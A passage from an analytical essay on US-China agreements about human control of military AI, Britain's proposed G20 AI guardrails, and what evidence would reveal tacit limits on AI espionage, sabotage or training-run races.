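Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that it should not act alone in "major military actions". The first limit is broader than the second. Many warships can shoot down incoming missiles without waiting for an order, which the broader limit would seem to forbid and the narrower one would probably allow. By Schelling's standard, a limit is weak if the person announcing it describes it in two different ways. In November 2024 Biden and Xi had agreed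 on a clearer limit, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

China may not understand the new agreement as Bessent does. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported Xi as saying that the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but did not mention a military agreement (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the agreement would work. EconoTimes reported that Trump also told other Pacific leaders on the day of the meeting that he opposed global rules that might constrain AI (*Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

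So far these agreements cover conduct and warnings, as the intelligence-contest model would predict, and neither country has accepted a limit on what it may build. But the agreements are public and negotiated rather than tacit, and nobody outside the two governments can tell whether they have changed anyone's behaviour. The arms-race model also easily explains the lack of a limit on capability, since neither side has offered a way to verify one. Bessent still calls America's technological lead its best defence. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) think the new chip restrictions could strain relations before Trump and Xi meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

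### Britain's proposal

Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), published on 30 November, sets out four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing those risks. The public should have confidence that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors. Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI may soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement.

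The proposal would not cap anyone's capabilities or restrict theft and sabotage, so it fits neither model closely. Independent checking is probably its most useful part for restraint between states, because experts with access to a laboratory could see things that satellite images do not show. For the same reason, China and the United States may be reluctant to let them in. Britain plans to publish details of new international standards before the Miami summit, and has offered other countries the help of its AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models.

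### What a kept limit would look like

The strongest evidence of a tacit limit would be a record of a government rejecting an operation. For example, a declassified file or a defector might show that Chinese intelligence could have corrupted an American training run but chose not to because it expected the Americans to do the same in return. If it held back only to protect its access, its restraint would not be evidence of a tacit limit.

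Without such records, researchers could compare how the same hackers treat different victims. If a Chinese group only copied files at American laboratories but also wrecked systems at similar laboratories in countries too weak to retaliate, that would show it was able and willing to do damage, and fear of retaliation would be the obvious explanation for its restraint in America. If it only copied files in both places, that would suggest it preferred stealing to sabotage. The comparison would work only if investigators were about as good at finding break-ins in the weaker countries as in America.

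The best evidence for the arms-race model would be an agreement to limit large training runs, with inspectors or tamper-proof meters in the data centres. If both governments instead slowed down at about the same time without being able to check on each other, the model's explanation of why states hold back would be wrong, and so would the intelligence-contest model's prediction that tacit limits will be found mainly in conduct.

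A change in expectations would test either kind of limit. If officials in both countries came to believe that superintelligence was a year away, the repeated game predicts that they would start to break limits they had previously kept, beginning with those where violations are hardest to detect. Investigators might only discover the violations later, from old network records. If the limits held, either the officials did not expect the winner to gain a decisive advantage, or they feared the technology more than they feared the other country.
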